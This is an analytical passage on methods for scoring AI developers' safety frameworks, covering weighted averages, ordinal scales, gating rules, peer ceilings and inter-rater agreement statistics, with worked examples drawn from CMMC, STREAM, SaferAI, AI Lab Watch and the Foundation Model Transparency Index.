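Assessors of US defence contractors have better access, and their rules leave little room for estimates. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers how contractors protect certain unclassified government information. The final rule, published in the Federal Register as *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), phases in the requirements over three years. Level 2 has 110 requirements, taken from the NIST standard SP 800-171, according to the Department of Defense's *CMMC Alignment to NIST Standards* (2025). *CMMC Level 2*, by the law firm McDermott, traces its point scale to a 2020 assessment method.

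A contractor starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it doesn't meet, according to the *CMMC Scoring Methodology* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations (as of 9 June 2026). The deduction is five points if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of the contractor's network or theft of the protected information, three if the effect on security would be specific and confined, and one if it would be limited or indirect. Since 42 of the requirements carry a fixed five-point deduction, the total can fall well below zero. A contractor that had the mandatory security plan but met none of the other requirements would score −203.

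Only two requirements allow a reduced deduction:

| Requirement | Weaker version | Deduction for the weaker version | Deduction if absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) | Only remote and privileged users have it | 3 | 5 |
| Encryption validated against a federal standard | The contractor encrypts the information, but without validation | 3 | 5 |

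The first of these has a clear rationale. Organisations usually introduce multi-factor authentication for remote and privileged users first, because those users are fewer and more critical. A contractor that has covered them has probably removed much of the risk, so it recovers two of the five points.

Two assessors who agree on the facts should therefore reach the same deduction, at least when the facts fit the rule. But suppose a contractor requires the second login step for ordinary staff and exempts its administrators, which protects more people but leaves out some of the most important ones. The rule deducts three points for covering "only" remote and privileged users and five for covering nobody. Neither description fits this contractor, so an assessor would have to decide which was closer, much as a rater does when a company falls between two described levels.

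All the other scored requirements in CMMC are pass/fail. Each has a set of objectives, and a contractor that misses even one fails the requirement and takes the full deduction, with no partial credit for the objectives it met. On a five-point requirement, a contractor that misses one objective loses five points, the same as a contractor that meets none.

CMMC also requires contractors to have a plan for fixing each unmet requirement, but the plan is "not a substitute for a completed requirement", and the requirement stays unmet. Drafts and unapproved policies don't count as evidence either. However, assessors treat temporary deficiencies as met if the contractor has reviewed them and can show progress towards correcting them. Assessors can examine this progress, which they usually can't do with an intention.

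This approach would be harder to apply to frontier AI developers. Security specialists have a reasonable idea of what multi-factor authentication for administrators achieves on its own, but much less is known about how much a half-finished programme for detecting scheming reduces the risk. A rater could still set a fixed award of 40% for it that others could apply consistently, but the figure would be a guess.

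### Minimum and full credit in STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting on dangerous-capability tests, comes closer to a workable rule for AI developers. It sets out 28 criteria for what a model report should disclose about benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. For each criterion, it describes a minimum and the further information needed for full credit.

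| Criterion | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The people whose results serve as a comparison for the model | How many took part, and their qualifications | How the testers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Time to consider the results before release | Some statement of how long the relevant teams had | A rough figure, such as dates or a number of days |
| An example question | One test item with a sample answer | Whether the item is representative of the test |

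A report gets no points for a criterion if it omits any of the minimum information, half a point if it includes all of it, and a full point if it also includes all or most of the information for full credit. Including some of the full-credit information normally can't make up for a gap in the minimum. For example, a report that describes at length how the testers recruited their experts, but omits how many there were, gets zero for that criterion.

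STREAM is stricter here than a count of elements, which would give that report credit for whatever it disclosed. The advantage is that all reports with half a point for the same criterion provide the same basic information. For example, any report with half a point for the human comparison gives the number of participants and their qualifications. Under a count of elements, two companies with three out of five may have little in common.

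STREAM also lets a developer leave sensitive details out of its report without losing credit if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party vouches for them. Readers can then see who checked the details, though most can't check them themselves.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two of them independently recorded the evidence for each element and wrote a short rationale for each score. All three then met to settle disagreements, using a majority vote in a few cases, and sent the results to the companies for comment. They thought that some subjective judgment was unavoidable even with such detailed rules, and that reasonable observers could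 disagree with some of their scores. The phrase "all or most" clearly leaves room for such disagreement.

Reed and colleagues' results show how much difference half points can make. For each of 23 criteria, they identified the best reporting in any of the three documents. Eight criteria were fully met, eight were partly met, and seven weren't met at all. With yes/no scoring, this combined best practice would score 35% if only fully met criteria counted and 70% if partly met ones counted too. With half points it scores 52%, and readers can see from the individual ratings which criteria account for the difference.

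A report that earns a half point can still omit something important. In its report on o3, OpenAI stated that it had used a multiple-choice format with a single correct answer for a virology test, on which both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of the original results could easily have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. OpenAI couldn't have compared its format with a later recommendation, but the example shows why describing the method alone may not be enough.

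McCaslin and colleagues think a report must earn full credit on every criterion to give outsiders enough information, so partial credit on any of them is not enough. They limit STREAM to the quality of reporting, so a developer could get every point by clearly describing a badly designed test. STREAM's levels are easier to check than most partly because they don't assess whether the test was good enough.

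### Percentages made from yes/no items

A rating can use percentage scores without giving partial credit. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on commitments they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes/no items and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and the average was 53.3%.

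Every item was worth either one point or nothing, so OpenAI's 83% means that it met 25 of the 30 items, not that it typically met 83% of what an item required. Two companies with the same percentage can have met different items. Palantir, Inflection, Stability AI and Scale AI all scored 36.7%, or 11 items. A reader can look up which 11 items each company met and the evidence for each, but the percentage alone doesn't show how safe a company is.

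The yes/no format gives no credit for meeting part of a criterion. To get the point for trust and safety teams, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did. A company that named its team but disclosed nothing about its resources or authority got zero, the same as a company that didn't mention a team. Scoring each element separately might have given the company that named its team half a point.

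Some companies also got full points despite serious reservations. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though Wang and colleagues noted that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They had decided to credit constructive steps that met a minimum standard, even when a company's other behaviour counted against it. A rater making an estimate could have weighed both facts, but readers would then have had to trust the rater's judgement.

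Wang and colleagues chose yes/no items to make the commitments easier to score and to reduce subjectivity, but they acknowledge that the format can lose valuable information. The two scorers still had to use judgment, and they initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, often because the commitments were vague.

Partial credit does appear at the commitment level, where items are grouped together. The commitment to protect model weights has three items: cybersecurity practices, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on who can access the weights. OpenAI met all but the insider-threat item, so it scored 66.7% for the commitment. Counting items this way has the usual weakness of treating them as equally important. If the most likely thief is an employee, that score may be too high.

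The same grouping can give high scores to companies that a commitment doesn't apply to. Fourteen of the 16 companies got 100% for the commitment to label AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they didn't make models that produce either. CMMC similarly counts an objective that doesn't apply as met. That makes sense for a contractor with no public website to protect, since there is no gap in its security, but in a ranking of companies it inflates some totals. The average score for the labeling commitment was 92.2% across all 16 companies, but 83.9% among the eight whose models could produce audio or images.

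## From levels to a total score: weights, averages and gating rules

The study of the White House commitments weighted its 30 items equally. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch give their criteria different weights and take a weighted average. Other raters could use the lowest score as the total, or apply a gating rule. The choice can change which company ranks first even when everyone agrees on the individual scores.

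### A weighted average, step by step

The formula for a weighted average is:

Total = (w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + wₙ × sₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each s is a company's score on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. If the weights add up to 100%, the rater can skip the division and add up the weighted scores.

The Future of Life Institute published SaferAI's scores from July 2025, which include a group of criteria on risk tolerance. Three of these, each weighted 33%, concern how precisely a company defines its tolerance, that is, whether it does so in words, partly in numbers (for example, by giving a probability for a described scenario), or fully in numbers, as severity multiplied by probability.

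| Company | In words | Partly in numbers | Fully in numbers | Average | Risk tolerance total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 0% | 20% | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Meta | 90% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 24% |
| xAI | 90% | 75% | 50% | 71% | 57% |

The average makes up 80% of the total. The other 20% depends on how the company arrives at its tolerance, such as whether it consults the public or regulators. All five companies scored 0% on that part, so each total is simply 80% of the average. For xAI, 33% of 90, 75 and 50 comes to 71, and 80% of that is 57. (The scores are for a draft framework that xAI has since replaced.)

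The risk tolerance total makes up 35% of the score for risk analysis, and the other 65% covers how the company turns its tolerance into thresholds and safeguards. Risk analysis is in turn a quarter of the overall score. xAI's 33-point lead over Meta on risk tolerance therefore amounts to about 12 points in risk analysis and less than 3 overall. Meta still scored higher in risk analysis, by 36% to 31%, because it scored 43% on the larger part and xAI scored 18%.

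With this many layers, some criteria have little effect on the total score. In the risk identification scores that the Future of Life Institute published at the same time, one criterion is whether a company has a way to feed red-teaming results into its models of how harm could happen. Its weight is 15% of 40% of 40% of 25%, or 0.6% of the total.

The three criteria for defining a tolerance also overlap. A tolerance stated fully in numbers satisfies all three, so they are effectively three levels of one criterion, which SaferAI entered as separate items. With equal weights, each level adds a third of the points. That may be reasonable, but it is a decision about how much numbers matter, and it would be easier to notice and dispute if SaferAI had combined the three into one criterion.

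Publishing the scores and weights lets readers check the arithmetic, which they couldn't do with a single expert grade. In SaferAI's July 2025 table, three criteria on key risk indicators (measurable signs that a model has become more dangerous) have weights of 45%, 45% and 10%. Anthropic's scores of 90%, 50% and 0% should give 63%, but the table has 51%. xAI's 50%, 75% and 0% should give 56%, not 33%, and Meta's 50%, 0% and 10% should give 23.5%, not 33%. With the recalculated figures, xAI gets 36% for risk analysis and Meta gets just under 35%, which reverses their published order. SaferAI may have applied a rule that the table doesn't mention.

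### Why averaging levels is questionable

SaferAI describes seven levels: 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. A weighted average treats moving from 25% to 50% as worth two and a half times as much as moving from 0% to 10%, but nothing in the descriptions shows that it is.

Stelling and colleagues say they put the levels closer together near the ends of the scale because distinguishing absence from minimal presence takes more precision than distinguishing between the middle levels. That is a reason to include a 10% level, but we can't infer from it how much safer a company becomes by reaching that level.

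The objection to averaging such numbers goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorted scales by how far someone can renumber them without losing their meaning. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) gives the underlying principle that we should use only statistics that survive a change from one legitimate set of numbers to another. Average lengths pass this test, because a group that is taller on average in inches is also taller on average in centimetres. On an ordinal scale, any numbers in the right order are legitimate, so a comparison of averages may not survive the change. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* quotes Stevens's view that computing means from rank order alone is "of questionable propriety".

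To see how this could affect SaferAI's ratings, suppose a hypothetical company scored 25% on each of the three criteria for defining a tolerance, while Meta scored 90%, 0% and 0%.

| Numbers for the seven levels | Meta (90%, 0%, 0%) | Invented company (25%, 25%, 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90, 100 | 30 | 25 |
| Equal steps: 0, 17, 33, 50, 67, 83, 100 | 28 | 33 |

Meta's lead depends entirely on the numbers SaferAI chose. With equal steps between levels, Meta falls behind, even though both companies' levels and the level descriptions stay the same.

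Hubbard and Evans criticized ordinal scales in *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (2010). *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) summarizes Hubbard's critique and describes two main types of scoring method, one of which is the weighted score, which combines several ordered scales. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) builds on this work and recommends replacing the scales with quantities such as ranges of values and probability distributions.

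That is good advice for someone estimating the chance of a cyberattack, but a rater of safety frameworks can't easily follow it. There is, at least in principle, a true probability that a stolen model will contribute to a disaster, but no obvious quantity corresponds to how well a company has described its risk committee. A rater could try to estimate how much the committee reduces the chance of a catastrophe, but at present that estimate would probably be even harder to check than a level.

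### When an average is good enough

Many statisticians reject the idea that the type of scale determines which statistics are allowed. Any numbers can be averaged, and an average of ordinal scores may still be a useful summary. For a rating, it makes sense to test whether the order of the companies changes when the levels are spaced differently.

The simplest test is to compare companies two at a time. If one scores at least as high as the other on every criterion, and higher on at least one, it stays ahead with any spacing between levels and any positive weights. The five companies in the risk tolerance table form ten pairs, and nine meet this condition. For example, xAI scores at least as high as Meta on all three criteria and much higher on two.

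The exception is Meta and OpenAI, because Meta scores higher for a tolerance stated in words (90% against 50%) and OpenAI scores higher for one stated partly in numbers (10% against 0%). With equal weights, OpenAI would overtake Meta only if a rise from 0% to 10% counted for more than a rise from 50% to 90%. This seems unlikely, since 10% means a company barely acknowledges a practice, so the order of the five companies is fairly secure.

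A rater can also recalculate the totals with different spacing between levels. With equal steps, the risk tolerance totals would be 9% for Anthropic, 18% for OpenAI, 4% for Google DeepMind, 22% for Meta and 53% for xAI. The order stays the same, and no total changes by more than four percentage points. Publishing a few such versions would answer much of the objection to averaging.

One developer is less likely to lead on every criterion when there are more criteria. In the ratings by Stelling and colleagues, which use 65 criteria, Anthropic and OpenAI each lead on many, and their totals are only one percentage point apart (34% and 33%). Their ranking may depend on the spacing between levels, the weights or both.

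### The lowest score, gates and alternative routes

An average lets a good score on one criterion make up for a bad score on another. Other rules limit this, and some of them need only the order of the levels. Here is what several rules do to the same three scores for defining a tolerance:

| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 8% | 20% | 3% | 30% | 71% |
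| Median (middle score) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Rungs passed in order, pass mark 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Rungs passed in order, pass mark 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Stevens accepted the median for ordinal scales. It puts OpenAI ahead of Meta, because it ignores how good Meta's one high score is.

Taking the lowest score makes sense when one failure defeats everything else. For example, if a company's security is so weak that anyone can steal its model, its filters against misuse won't stop the thief. But the lowest score often can't distinguish between companies when most are missing something. Four of the five get 0% here, and xAI would too if the rule also covered consulting the public and regulators, where all five scored 0%. A company at 0% would also get no credit for improving anything except its weakest point.

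A gating rule suits criteria that build on one another. A company has to meet one criterion before the next one counts, as in the process assessments that car makers use. This keeps more information than reporting only the lowest score, but the result depends on the pass mark. Meta and OpenAI tie at a pass mark of 50%, but Meta is ahead at 75%.

SaferAI doesn't gate the total score, but it has a gate within at least one criterion. A company can earn partial credit for having a process to gather proof that its security measures are good enough. To score more than 50%, it must provide evidence before its models reach the capability that requires those measures. Amazon scores highest on this criterion, at 50%, because it uses formal methods (mathematical proofs about software) to verify some of its security.

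SaferAI also has a rule that can raise a score when companies can reach the same goal in different ways. The score for safeguards against misuse is normally a weighted average, with 60% for how precisely the company defines them and 40% for proof that they work. But if the company scores higher for having outsiders verify the safeguards, that score replaces the average. The rule is meant to keep a company with strong outside verification from losing points for not also producing its own proof.

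G42 comes closest to benefiting from this rule. It scored 50% for its definitions and 0% for proof, a weighted average of 30%, and 25% for outside verification. The higher figure counts, so its score for safeguards is 30%. If G42 made verification by independent experts mandatory and earned 75% for it, that score would rise to 75%. The rule also exists for security measures, but it didn't change any of the twelve companies' scores because outside verification was so rare.

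Taking the higher score is sensible only if the routes are alternatives. It would be a bad rule for risk tolerance, because Meta and xAI would both get 90% even though only xAI gave numbers.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, propose to grade safety frameworks from A to F on seven criteria in three categories: effectiveness (whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it), adherence (whether the company will follow it) and assurance (whether outsiders can confirm both).

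"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" doesn't recommend a single overall grade, partly because the criteria probably aren't equally important. A framework could get an F for credibility and robustness, the two criteria for effectiveness, and an A for the other five. If an A is worth 5 points and an F is worth 0, that framework would average 3.6, between a C and a B, even though there would be little reason to think it would keep anyone safe.

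However, Alaga and colleagues expect readers to average the grades in their heads anyway, so they suggest that a formula for an overall grade might be important. In a footnote, they offer one possibility:

(weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

Multiplying does penalise low scores. If effectiveness is 0, the total is 0, however good the rest is. But the weights don't work. The order of multiplication makes no difference, so the formula is the same as:

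(weight 1 × weight 2 × weight 3) × (effectiveness × adherence × assurance)

When a rater multiplies weighted scores together, the product of the weights is the same for every company. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, every total is three times as large as it would be without weights, so the ranking stays the same. Giving the 3 to assurance instead of effectiveness would not change any total. For the weights to affect the ranking, the rater has to raise each score to the power of its weight before multiplying.

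The table compares two frameworks. One has an E for effectiveness and an A for each of the other two categories, and the other has three Cs.

| Rule | E, A, A | C, C, C |
|---|---|---|
| Average, with F = 0 and A = 5 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Product without weights | 25 | 27 |
| Product with multiplying weights of 3, 1 and 1 | 75 | 81 |
| Product with exponents of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Product without weights, with F = 1 and A = 6 | 72 | 64 |

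In the last row, adding one point to every grade raises both averages by one and leaves their order alone, but it reverses the order of the products. It also removes the penalty of a zero, since an F now multiplies the total by one. So a rater who multiplies letter grades has to know what level of performance counts as zero, as well as how far apart the grades are, which averaging already requires. A gating rule would be a simpler way to stop a framework with an F for effectiveness from getting a good overall grade.

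### Who chooses the weights

AI Lab Watch publishes its weights on its front page, so readers can reproduce its totals. This is how it arrived at 27% for Anthropic in July 2025:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic's score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 11.88 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 0.63 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 9.52 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 1.44 |
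| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0.36 |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 2.80 |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 0.84 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **27.47** |

Over three quarters of the total comes from risk assessment and research. Scheming has the second-largest weight, at 21%, but has almost no effect on the ranking because all seven companies scored between 2% and 8% on it. The gap between the best and worst companies on scheming is worth just over one point, compared with more than nine points for research.

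Meta and xAI have different total scores only because of the category weights. Both scored 1% for risk assessment, 2% for scheming, 28% in one other category and zero in the rest. Meta's 28% was for boosting research, which has a weight of 14%, while xAI's was for sharing information about risks, which has a weight of 8%. As a result, Meta's total is 5% and xAI's is 3%. If all seven categories had equal weights, the two companies would tie. The top three companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, would stay in the same order, at about 26%, 20% and 15%.

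Stein-Perlman based the weights on how important each criterion currently was for safety and how much signal it provided. Security against the most capable attackers, for example, might matter enormously, but an outsider may learn little about it from public documents. If a rater gives security a lower weight for that reason, readers can't tell from the number whether the rater thinks it is unimportant or just hard to see.

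SaferAI's raters also set weights according to their own view of what matters for effective risk management. They probably couldn't avoid this, since nobody has the accident data needed to estimate the weights. Equal weights would still depend on the raters' judgment, because someone has to decide how many criteria to write about each topic. If a rater splits outside testing into four criteria and leaves security as one, outside testing gets four times the weight.

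### Counting the same thing twice

In SaferAI's ratings, for example, outside scrutiny has no category of its own but comes up in seven criteria, which cover finding unknown risks, validating risk models, reviewing and repeating tests of both models and safeguards, and auditing. Together these criteria make up about 10.5% of the total score, more than the 8.75% for setting a risk tolerance. SaferAI may well think outside scrutiny deserves that much, but readers would have to add up the weights themselves to see the total.

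One change in a framework can therefore affect several scores. When xAI revised its framework in August 2025, it dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues report that this lowered its scores for outside verification of safeguards, outside replication of evaluations and involvement of external auditors. Lowering all three is defensible because the criteria are not identical, but a reader who sees three low scores might think xAI had three separate problems.

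Double counting can also happen when one practice causes another. SaferAI left internal governance out of its 2024 ratings partly for this reason. It described governance as largely upstream of the variables it already rated, so adding it directly might count the same strengths twice. For example, a company with a powerful risk committee may write better thresholds because of it and get points for both the committee and the thresholds.

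SaferAI said at the time that it wanted to include governance in a later version, and governance now makes up a quarter of the total. There is a good argument for including it, because governance criteria can at least show who is supposed to be able to stop a release, which written thresholds don't. But including it affects which company ranks first. In the ratings by Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34% to 33%, largely because it scores 49% for governance and OpenAI scores 35%. Without governance, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29%. If the other three dimensions share the remaining weight equally, OpenAI takes the lead when the weight on governance falls below roughly 19%.

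A one-point lead that depends on a debatable weight is better described as a tie. Raters could show this by publishing the range of weights over which each company keeps its rank.

### The peer ceiling

Stelling and colleagues also use their weights to estimate how well a company could do by copying its competitors. They take the highest score any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion and combine these scores using the same weights. The result, which they call the peer ceiling, is 51%. The median company scored 18%, and the best scored 34%.

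| Dimension | Median | Best company | Published peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% | 75% |

The published ceiling for risk analysis looks wrong. It equals OpenAI's score, but different companies lead on different criteria, so combining the best scores should give a higher result than any single company's, as it does in the other three dimensions. The detailed results list ceilings of 23% for setting a risk tolerance and 48% for putting it into operation. With weights of 35% and 65%, these average about 39%, which would raise the overall ceiling from 51% to about 54%.

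The correction affects the interpretation more than the total. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may have an adoption problem, because good practices exist but few companies use them, while risk analysis may have an innovation problem, because good practices may not exist yet. They base this partly on the small 11-point gap between the median and the ceiling for risk analysis. With the corrected ceiling of 39%, the gap is 22 points. It is still the smallest of the four, but companies could apparently improve their risk analysis a good deal by copying one another.

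The peer ceiling is evidence against the claim that a commitment is too demanding. If Anthropic can commit to testing its models at fixed intervals, and G42 can set up a risk committee, other companies need a reason for not doing the same. The ceiling is also well below 100%, so a company that copied every leading commitment would still fall far short of SaferAI's standard.

A total that combines the highest score on each criterion doesn't show that one company could do all of these things at once. No company has tried, and some commitments may need the same staff or be harder to keep at a larger company. For 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score comes from a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. As Stelling and colleagues note, companies with less capable models may be under less pressure to carry out what they promise, which makes ambitious promises easier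 to publish. A company gives up little by committing to pause development if it doesn't expect to build a model dangerous enough to trigger the pause.

The method also tends to set the ceiling too high. If raters are sometimes a little too generous and sometimes a little too strict, the highest of twelve scores on each criterion is more likely to be a generous one. Adding companies could raise the ceiling even if they were no better than the existing ones, but could never lower it.

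## Whether different raters give the same level

Two people can score the same evidence separately to find out how large raters' errors are. Inter-rater agreement is how often their scores match, usually corrected for matches expected by chance.

### Percentage agreement, kappa and weighted kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of compared scores that are identical. It can be high by chance alone when one answer is very common. On yes-or-no items, two raters who each answered "no" at random 90% of the time would agree on 82% of the items on average without reading any evidence (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

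Cohen's kappa corrects for this. El Emam (1998), in *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies*, gives a formula equivalent to:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The chance agreement for one level is the share of scores that one rater put at that level times the share that the other rater put there, and the total chance agreement is the sum over all levels. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict.

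Ordinary kappa treats 25% against 50% as just as bad a disagreement as 0% against 100%. Weighted kappa takes the distance into account:

Weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed distance ÷ average distance expected by chance)

The distance can be the number of steps between the two scores (linear weights) or the square of that number (quadratic weights). The distance expected by chance is the average distance when every score from one rater is paired with every score from the other.

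Suppose two raters score an invented company on ten criteria, using SaferAI's seven levels. In the yes/no version of the scale, a score of 50% or more counts as a yes.

| Criterion | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Same level? | Same yes/no? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0% | 10% | No | Yes |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 10% | 25% | No | Yes |
| 5 | 25% | 10% | No | Yes |
| 6 | 25% | 50% | No | No |
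| 7 | 50% | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 50% | 75% | No | Yes |
| 9 | 75% | 75% | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 90% | 75% | No | Yes |

The two raters agree on nine of the ten criteria when they answer yes or no. Rater 1 says yes to four criteria and Rater 2 to five, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.80. They agree on only four criteria when they use the seven levels. Chance agreement is then 17%, and kappa falls to 0.28.

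But all six disagreements are by a single step, so the average distance between ratings is 0.6 steps. The average expected by chance is 1.72 steps, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.65 with linear weights. With quadratic weights, it is 0.87.

El Emam lists several sets of labels for these numbers. In the best known, Landis and Koch call 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and anything above 0.80 "almost perfect", though they concede the boundaries are arbitrary. The same ten pairs of scores could therefore count as fair or almost perfect, depending on how much a near miss matters.

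Near misses can matter when a rating has a total score. With equal weights, Rater 1 would give this company 33.5% and Rater 2 would give it 38%. That 4.5-point gap is much bigger than the one point between Anthropic and OpenAI in SaferAI's ratings. Across 65 equally weighted criteria, random disagreements of this size would mostly cancel out, typically moving a total by less than two points. But if Rater 2 is consistently more generous, adding criteria won't remove that part of the gap.

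### What the AI ratings report

For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, two researchers independently score every company on every yes/no item, then settle their disagreements by discussion and give the companies a chance to respond. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) reports 85.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.67. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports 85.3% agreement, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports 89.4%.

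We can estimate kappa for the later editions by assuming that both researchers answered yes at about the same rate as in the final scores. For the first edition, this method gives 0.68, very close to the published figure. The table also includes the two scorers' initial agreement in the study of the White House commitments.

| Rating | Scores compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index, 2023 | 1,000 | 85.2% | 0.67 (published) |
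| Transparency Index, 2024 | 1,400 | 85.3% | About 0.70 |
| Transparency Index, 2025 | 1,300 | 89.4% | About 0.78 |
| White House commitments | 480 | 75.6% | About 0.51 |

So yes/no items don't guarantee high agreement. The White House items came from vaguely worded commitments, while the index gives each item a definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. In 2025 the index also replaced some broad items with more specific ones, which may be why agreement rose. However, the companies changed too, and the average score fell from 58 to 41. The lower scores may also have raised agreement, since raters can easily agree about a company that discloses nothing.

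Stelling and colleagues' description of SaferAI's rating process includes no agreement statistic, and the process couldn't have produced one. One researcher did the initial scoring for risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment, and another did it for governance. Two more researchers then reviewed all the scores, and the team "iterated until disagreements were minimal". Because the reviewers were checking existing scores, there was never a second independent set to compare with the first.

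Each criterion had one initial scorer for all twelve companies, so a strict or generous scorer would have affected every company in much the same way. Comparisons between governance and the other three dimensions are less reliable, because they may partly reflect a difference between two scorers. The suggestion that governance practices are unusually well developed at the best companies depends on such a comparison.

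SaferAI gives quotes and reasons for all 780 scores (12 companies times 65 criteria). Together with its suggestions for improvement, these come to more than 100,000 words. A reader who doubts a score can see why the company got it, which is more useful than an unexplained number, but can't learn from this how often someone starting from the frameworks alone would have chosen the same level.

The boundaries between levels are open to dispute. SaferAI gives 25% for a criterion that is "partially addressed with limited information" and 50% for one that is "moderately addressed with decent information". Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable evaluators might disagree about such cases. Their write-up gives G42 25% for internal audit in one place and 10% in another. This may be a typing error or a leftover from an earlier round of scoring, but the two figures are adjacent levels, between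 which raters would be expected to waver.

A new rater could measure the agreement with fairly little work by scoring 100 of the 780 pairs using only the frameworks, the criteria and the level descriptions, without looking at SaferAI's scores or reasons. That would give the percentage agreement to within about ten points, which is enough to tell whether raters usually match.

### Why consensus is not agreement

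If two raters start at 25% and 75% and settle on 50% after discussion, their final scores agree as fully as those of two raters who both chose 50% at the start. If one of them is more senior or more stubborn, the consensus may just be that person's score. Discussion is still useful because it catches passages that one rater overlooked, but agreement afterwards doesn't show that another team would reach the same result.

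You need a second team to test whether a team's consensus levels can be reproduced. *Retrospective use of the pragmatic explanatory continuum indicator*, a study of a tool for describing medical trials, used two pairs of reviewers, each made up of a clinician and a methodologist. All four reviewers scored 30 trials independently, and each pair then agreed on consensus scores. The researchers calculated kappa within each pair before discussion, and then between the two pairs' consensus scores. Raters of AI developers could use the same design.

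AI Lab Watch had a single rater, Stein-Perlman, so there is no agreement to measure. The Future of Life Institute has seven reviewers, but not all of them grade every domain. It averages their grades and says it keeps the individual ones confidential. An average of C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F. Publishing the spread of grades for each domain, without names, would show readers how much the reviewers disagreed. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping the experts consistent with one another.

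Its grades for safety frameworks are still the closest thing to a second opinion on SaferAI's ratings. The reviewers used SaferAI's indicators, and SaferAI also supplied evidence, but the reviewers graded the frameworks themselves.

| Company | SaferAI's total | Future of Life Institute's grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
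| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two groups rank nine of the ten pairs of companies in the same order. The exception is Meta and Google DeepMind, which are one point apart in SaferAI's ratings. This is mildly reassuring about the ranking, but the groups shared evidence, so any mistakes in it could affect both ratings. Anthropic had also replaced its framework by the time the reviewers graded it. The comparison can't show whether the two groups give the same levels, because nobody has said what percentage a B− corresponds to.

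### Assessors who hear the same interviews

The best evidence about described levels for organisations comes from the SPICE trials, which tested drafts of the process assessment standard ISO/IEC 15504 in the 1990s. Researchers split each assessment team into two or more groups, and a group could be a single person. The groups attended the same interviews and read the same documents, then rated each process on the four-point scale from "not" to "fully" without discussing their judgments. They met to agree on a final rating only afterwards.

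El Emam pooled four of these studies, covering 75 assessments of single processes in 19 projects at seven European organisations. Five assessments were unusable. In one, an assessor had shown an extreme bias, and in the other four, both assessors had given the same rating throughout, which left kappa undefined (zero divided by zero). Anyone measuring agreement on safety frameworks would run into this problem. For example, SaferAI gave all twelve companies 0% for committing not to interfere with outsiders' findings. If a second rater gave them all 0% too, kappa for that criterion would be undefined despite the perfect agreement.

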